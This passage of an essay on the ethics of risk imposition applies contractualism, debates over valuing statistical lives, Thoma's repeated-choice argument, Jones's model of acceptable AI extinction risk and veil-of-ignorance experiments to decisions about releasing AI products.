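Scanlon's own theory, contractualism, offers an explanation. It holds that an action is right if we can justify it to others on grounds that none of them could reasonably reject. Each person can object only on their own behalf, so the viewers can't combine their objections, and the technician's objection to an hour of shocks is far stronger than any one viewer's objection to missing part of a match. When people on both sides face the same harm, Scanlon allows the number of people on each side to break the tie, so a contractualist can still save five people rather than one.

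Risk creates a dilemma for contractualism, as James (2012) explains in *Contractualism's (Not So) Slippery Slope*. If people can object to a policy ex post, based on what happened to them, most public policies become hard to justify, since most create some risk. If they can object only ex ante, based on their chances beforehand, contractualism may recommend the same policies as cost-benefit analysis.

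*Contractualism and social risk* (Frick, 2015) defends the ex ante version with a hypothetical virus that will kill a million children. A government can produce only one of two vaccines. The first saves every child but leaves each with a paralyzed leg. The second gives each child a 99.9% chance of escaping unharmed and a 0.1% chance of dying. About 1,000 children will die if the government chooses the second vaccine, but a parent thinking only of one child could reasonably prefer it, so Frick thinks the government may choose it.

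Now suppose doctors know exactly which 1,000 children the second vaccine will fail to protect. Those children can object to certain death, which is worse than a paralyzed leg, so the government must choose the first vaccine. Knowing who will die reverses the answer, even though the number of deaths is the same.

Ex ante reasoning seems to permit too much, because a rule that let doctors seize a few people at random for deadly experiments might improve everyone's chances of a long life. Frick answers that a policy must be justifiable to each person at every stage. Once the doctors have chosen someone, they can no longer tell that person that the experiment improves their chances. An AI company's justification for a launch can likewise stop being valid afterward. If staff discover that an update endangers users with a particular illness, they can't justify it to those users by saying that everyone's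 chances looked good before the launch.

The standards can give different answers about the emergency-call software described at the start, which prevents thirty deaths a year and causes ten. Suppose the errors affect only 100,000 rural residents, while the other 900,000 residents share the thirty prevented deaths. Each rural resident's annual risk of death rises by 1 in 10,000, and everyone else's falls by 1 in 30,000. The rural residents therefore have the stronger objection ex ante, although the software saves a net twenty lives a year.

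| | Aggregate view | Ex ante contractualism | Ex post contractualism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone shares the software's risks and protection equally | Approve | Approve | Approve |
| The errors fall only on rural residents | Approve | Reject | Approve |
| A chatbot saves 100 million users ten hours each and causes five deaths among them | Approve | Approve | Reject |

The approvals in the last column assume that causing a death is no worse than failing to prevent one, so thirty deaths outweigh ten. In the chatbot case, each user faces an added risk of 1 in 20 million, worth about 71 cents at the official value of a statistical life. Almost anyone would accept that risk to save ten hours, but no one's ten hours matter as much as another person's life.

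### Do statistical victims have weaker complaints?

Ex ante contractualism can turn the identified victim effect into a principle. Suppose a government can either rescue one miner who will otherwise die or remove a 1-in-100,000 risk of death from each of a million people. The miner has by far the strongest individual claim, so on this view the government should rescue the miner and let about ten other people die.

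The philosopher Michael Otsuka objected to discounting complaints in this way. If we are sure that somebody will die, somebody will have a complaint about death, and that complaint is no weaker because we don't yet know whose it is. On his view, we should discount for the chance that nobody will be harmed, but not for the chance that the victim will be someone else. His objection is serious for anyone who releases a product to millions, because the more people use it, the more certain it is that someone will die.

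Another philosopher, Caspar Hare, asked whether statistical victims are always particular people. Suppose a regulator delays a safer car for a year and thirty more people die. If the safer cars had been on the road, many journeys would have started or ended a few seconds earlier or later, so different crashes would have happened. There may be no fact about which thirty people would have lived. This is a problem for ex post complaints, because it is unclear who holds them. Ex ante complaints avoid it, because the delay slightly raised every road user's risk of death.

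In *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism*, Suikkanen argues that ex ante views give moral weight to irrelevant information about who people are. He tries to combine the two versions by counting both the harms people suffer and the risks they have to live with. This compromise seems sensible, but a regulator would still have to decide how much weight to give the harms and the risks.

The bioethicist Norman Daniels concluded in 2012 that reasonable people disagree about whether identified victims deserve priority. He has long argued that officials should handle such disagreements through a fair process, in which they publish their reasons and let people challenge them. By that standard, the FDA was not necessarily biased when it approved eteplirsen after hearing from boys in wheelchairs. But it would have to be willing to apply the same reasons to patients who couldn't come to a meeting.

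### The rights of statistical people

Heinzerling, the law professor who criticized the study of 500 life-saving measures, also objects to putting any price on statistical lives. In *The Rights of Statistical People* (Heinzerling, 2000), she imagines someone who would gain $10 million from another person's death. Nobody thinks this person may shoot the other because the gain exceeds the official value of a life. Yet a company may be allowed to keep causing deaths if stopping would cost more than the official value of the lives.

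Heinzerling doubts that anonymity explains why people treat statistical lives differently. In 1982, somebody put cyanide in capsules of the painkiller Tylenol, and the public reacted strongly although no one knew who would swallow them. Yet city dwellers walk past homeless people who are visibly in need. Heinzerling suspects that people help those they can identify *with*. If so, treating statistical lives differently could disguise indifference to people of another race or class.

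Economists often respond that they are pricing small risks, not lives. Heinzerling argues that their methods contradict this. If a statistical life were only a collection of risks, they would have to add a separate value for the deaths, and they don't. They also divide the value of a statistical life into years. The Food and Drug Administration, for example, started with a value of $5 million, drawn mostly from studies of male manual workers aged about 30, and converted it to $368,000 per year of life. It then adjusted that figure for disability and used the result to value mammograms for women.

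Heinzerling also thinks that uncertainty about a hazard doesn't justify putting a lower price on a life. Suppose scientists predict ten deaths, but an official thinks five is more realistic. Counting five deaths at full value gives the same total as counting ten at half value. But the first shows that the official is disputing the science, while the second makes the victims look less valuable.

Sunstein offers a case in which putting a price on risk respects people's rights. Everyone in a town would pay at most $60 to remove a 1-in-100,000 risk from the water, which implies a value of a statistical life (VSL) of $6 million. A rule that removed the risk but added $100 to every water bill would force people to buy safety when they would rather spend the money on something else, perhaps on reducing a bigger risk. They might pay more if they were richer, but the rule doesn't make them richer.

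Heinzerling's shooting victim gets nothing in return for dying, while Sunstein's townspeople save $100 each by living with the risk. Someone who chooses to use a chatbot and understands its dangers is more like the townspeople, and a pedestrian near a test car is more like the shooting victim, although the company doesn't want anyone to die. Sunstein accepts that a rule that fails a cost-benefit test can still improve welfare when someone other than the people it protects pays for it. But he wants regulators to follow the test unless there is a compelling case against it, because welfare is hard to measure directly.

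Heinzerling doesn't explain how to choose when both options kill people. A right not to be harmed by others can't settle whether to adopt the emergency-call software, because some residents will die either way.

### One choice or a hundred thousand

An AI system may make the same kind of choice many thousands of times. Thoma, in *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents*, shows that the right choice can depend on whether we look at one case or all of them. An automated rescue center can send its team to an accident where it will certainly save one person, or to another where it has a 50% chance of saving three people and will otherwise save nobody. The second option saves 1.5 people on average, but many people would choose the certain rescue, and Thoma thinks that is neither irrational nor immoral.

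If the center faces this choice 100 times, always taking the certain option saves 100 people. Always taking the gamble saves 150 on average, with only about a 1-in-2,000 chance of saving fewer than 100, so always taking the certain option now looks unreasonable.

Thoma's other example is a self-driving car approaching a person stumbling at the roadside. If the car stays in its lane, it has a 0.3% chance of killing that person. If it changes lanes, it has a 0.1% chance of a crash that kills two people in another car. Over 100,000 such encounters, staying in lane would kill about 300 people and changing lanes about 200.

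A driver who will face the situation once might reasonably stay in lane to avoid any chance of killing two people. A designer or regulator is choosing for all 100,000 encounters, and the policy of changing lanes will almost certainly kill fewer people. So Thoma argues that we have to decide whether a machine acts for its user or for the people who control the whole fleet. Acting for users respects their different attitudes to risk, while acting for designers and regulators saves more lives but gives companies and governments control over choices that individuals used to make.

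The case for adding up the encounters relies on Thoma's assumption that they are independent, but cars running the same software can share a flaw. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the software misjudges other cars' speed, in which case 1% of lane changes end in a fatal crash, and otherwise none do. The average risk is still 0.1%, or 200 deaths, but there is now a 10% chance of 2,000 deaths. Repeating the choice doesn't spread this risk, because either all the cars have the flaw or none do. The executive is therefore taking one large gamble, and could reasonably prefer the 300 deaths out of caution.

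A gamble with a higher average may also have to be repeated many times before it reliably saves more people. If the rescue center's gamble had a 34% chance of success, it would save an average of 1.02 people per try. After 100 tries, it would still have about a 46% chance of having saved fewer people than the safe option. That chance would fall to 1% only after about 27,000 tries.

### How much risk of extinction is growth worth?

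No one can repeat a gamble on human extinction. The economist Charles Jones has calculated when such a gamble would be worth taking if the aim is to maximize total welfare. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023), AI raises consumption by 10% a year but creates a yearly risk of extinction. Society should keep using it as long as

yearly risk of extinction × value of a year of life < yearly growth

Jones measures the value of a year of life in years of consumption. A year of an American's life is worth about $250,000 and average consumption is about $40,000 a year, so the ratio is roughly 6. Multiplying a 1% risk by this ratio gives 6%, which is below the 10% threshold, so society should continue. A 2% risk gives 12%, so society should stop immediately.

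As people grow richer, a year of life becomes worth more relative to consumption. With a 1% risk, they should stop when that ratio reaches 10. How soon that happens depends on how fast the value of extra consumption falls, which economists call gamma. Doubling someone's consumption halves the value of an extra dollar if gamma is 1 and cuts it to a quarter if gamma is 2.

If gamma is 1, society should run the AI for 40 years, accepting a one-in-three chance of extinction to make consumption 55 times higher. If gamma is 2, it should stop after four and a half years, when consumption is 57% higher and the total risk of extinction has reached 4%. The acceptable risk therefore differs about eightfold depending on this one assumption about the value of money.

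In a second model, the danger comes all at once when society adopts AI. The highest acceptable risk is

1 − (welfare without AI ÷ welfare with AI)

Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year. Total welfare under Jones's formula is 325, in arbitrary units, when gamma is 2. For three values of gamma, the table shows the highest acceptable risk and the welfare if AI succeeds.

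| If AI succeeds | Welfare (gamma 2) | Gamma 1.01 | Gamma 2 | Gamma 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% growth | 342 | 35% | 4.9% | 1.9% |
| Infinite consumption at once | 350 | 93% | 7.1% | 2.6% |
| 10% growth and half the death rate | 458 | 57% | 29.0% | 26.5% |
| Infinite consumption and half the death rate | 467 | 95% | 30.4% | 26.9% |

With a gamma of 2, even infinite wealth adds little welfare, because people already have most of what consumption can provide. Halving the death rate adds much more, because it doubles life expectancy from 100 to 200 years and extra years don't lose value as extra dollars do.

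This is a more careful version of the investors' claim that delay causes deaths. How much risk is acceptable depends heavily on medical progress. The AI experts in the 2022 forecasting contest put the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 at 3%. With a gamma of 3, that risk is too high to accept for 10% growth alone, but acceptable if AI also doubles lifespans.

However, Jones compares adopting AI with never adopting it, and notes that waiting might be better if the risk can be reduced. By a rough calculation using his formulas, with a gamma of 2, a 20% risk, 10% growth and a halved death rate, adopting AI now is better than never adopting it, but waiting ten years is better still if the delay cuts the risk below about 17%. In *‘The AI Dilemma’*, Houlden extended the model to include pauses, and in 2025 corrected a coding error that had hidden some cases in which pausing was best.

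The model counts future generations by adding up the welfare of everyone alive at each date, but it discounts later years. When Jones gave the future more weight, the acceptable extinction risk in exchange for infinite consumption fell from 7.1% to 3.1% with a gamma of 2. If AI also halved the death rate, the acceptable risk rose to 91%, because longer lives benefited so many future people. Anyone who thinks it absurd to accept a 91% chance of extinction has a reason to doubt adding up welfare, or at least these assumptions.

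Jones's model doesn't account for consent. With a gamma of 2 and a 10% growth rate, someone who consumes $20,000 a year should accept a yearly extinction risk of up to 4%, while someone who consumes $80,000 should accept less than 0.8%. A planner who picks one figure for everybody overrules many people and can't ask those who aren't born yet. Jones also treats a 10% chance of extinction as equal to the certain death of 10% of the population. He acknowledges that many people would consider extinction worse, which would lower the acceptable risk.

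### Choosing without knowing who you would be

Imagining an equal chance of being anyone, as Harsanyi proposed, is one version of what the philosopher John Rawls called the veil of ignorance. *Veil-Of-Ignorance Reasoning Favors the Greater Good* (Huang, Greene and Bazerman, 2019) reports seven experiments, with 6,261 participants, that tested whether reasoning this way changes people's choices.

One experiment concerned a self-driving car that could save either its single passenger or nine pedestrians. Some participants first imagined that they had a one-in-ten chance of being the passenger and a nine-in-ten chance of being a pedestrian. They were more likely than those who hadn't done this exercise to favor a law requiring such cars to save the larger number. The exercise also made people more utilitarian about a medical dilemma, and more likely to give real money to the more effective of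 two charities.

*Moral Decision Making* (Martin, Kusev and colleagues, 2021) criticized the self-driving car experiment because a selfish person with those odds would also choose to save the pedestrians. But Harsanyi's argument works this way by design, since it turns self-interest into concern for everyone. The criticism matters more for interpreting what the participants learned, because they may have become more impartial, or they may have worked out their own best odds and then stuck with that answer. Huang and her coauthors report that anchoring on the first answer and reasoning about probability can't explain the effect.

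Later studies support the general idea, though none described here repeats the car experiment exactly. *Moral reasoning behind the veil of ignorance* (Bruno, Spoto and colleagues, 2023) describes another team's study, in which people given even odds of being the passenger or a pedestrian were more willing to save the larger number than people who imagined being only the passenger. In Bruno and colleagues' own study of 239 Italians, the veil affected participants' judgments, but the effect seemed to depend on the order in which they received information.

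*Veil-of-Ignorance Reasoning Mitigates Self-Serving Bias* (Huang, Bernhard and colleagues) tested the exercise on who should get scarce ventilators during the COVID-19 pandemic. Older participants normally opposed giving priority to the young, but supported it after imagining that they didn't know their own age. The team, made up of the original researchers and two colleagues, found this with 414 people and again with 1,276, so the result has been repeated, but not by independent researchers.

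People behind a veil of ignorance don't always favor the greatest total benefit. *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems with principles of justice* (Weidinger et al., 2023) describes five studies at Google DeepMind in which people chose a principle for an AI assistant to follow. *DeepMind scientists demonstrate the value of using the “veil of ignorance”* (Dolan, 2023) reports that those who didn't know their own position more often wanted the assistant to help the worst off. Rawls expected this result, but Harsanyi expected people to favor the greatest total, so the exercise may reduce selfishness without settling whether to add up benefits. None of these experiments studied executives or regulators who make decisions about AI.

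### When the decision-maker bears little of the risk

Suppose an executive can release a product that will earn $500 million for a million shareholders. It will also add a 1-in-100,000 risk of death for each of a million bystanders, who get nothing from it. At the official value of a statistical life, the ten expected deaths count as a loss of $142 million.

If the $500 million is a real gain to society and not just money taken from competitors, a standard cost-benefit test favors the release. As Hammitt and Treich explain, a policy passes this test if the winners *could* compensate the losers, even if they don't.

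An ex ante contractualist would say that a bystander could reasonably reject a release without payment, because the company could give each bystander $142 for the added risk and still keep $358 million. This fairer alternative would cost each shareholder only $142. Someone who reasons ex post would reject the release even with payment, since no shareholder's $500 matters as much as a bystander's life. Heinzerling would also deny that the profit gives the company permission to kill.

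Reasoning behind the veil would make the executive imagine being a bystander, but it wouldn't correct a false estimate of the risk. An executive who sincerely believed the risk was 1 in 10 million would expect only a tenth of a death and could approve the release under most of these standards. Sah and Loewenstein's experiments with advisers suggest that people who profit from an estimate may come to believe it.

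Extinction is different because the executive would die too, but only as one of eight billion people. A 5% chance of extinction means 400 million expected deaths among people alive today. On the aggregate view, the executive's willingness to take that chance counts no more than anyone else's. For a contractualist, it removes only the executive's own objection.
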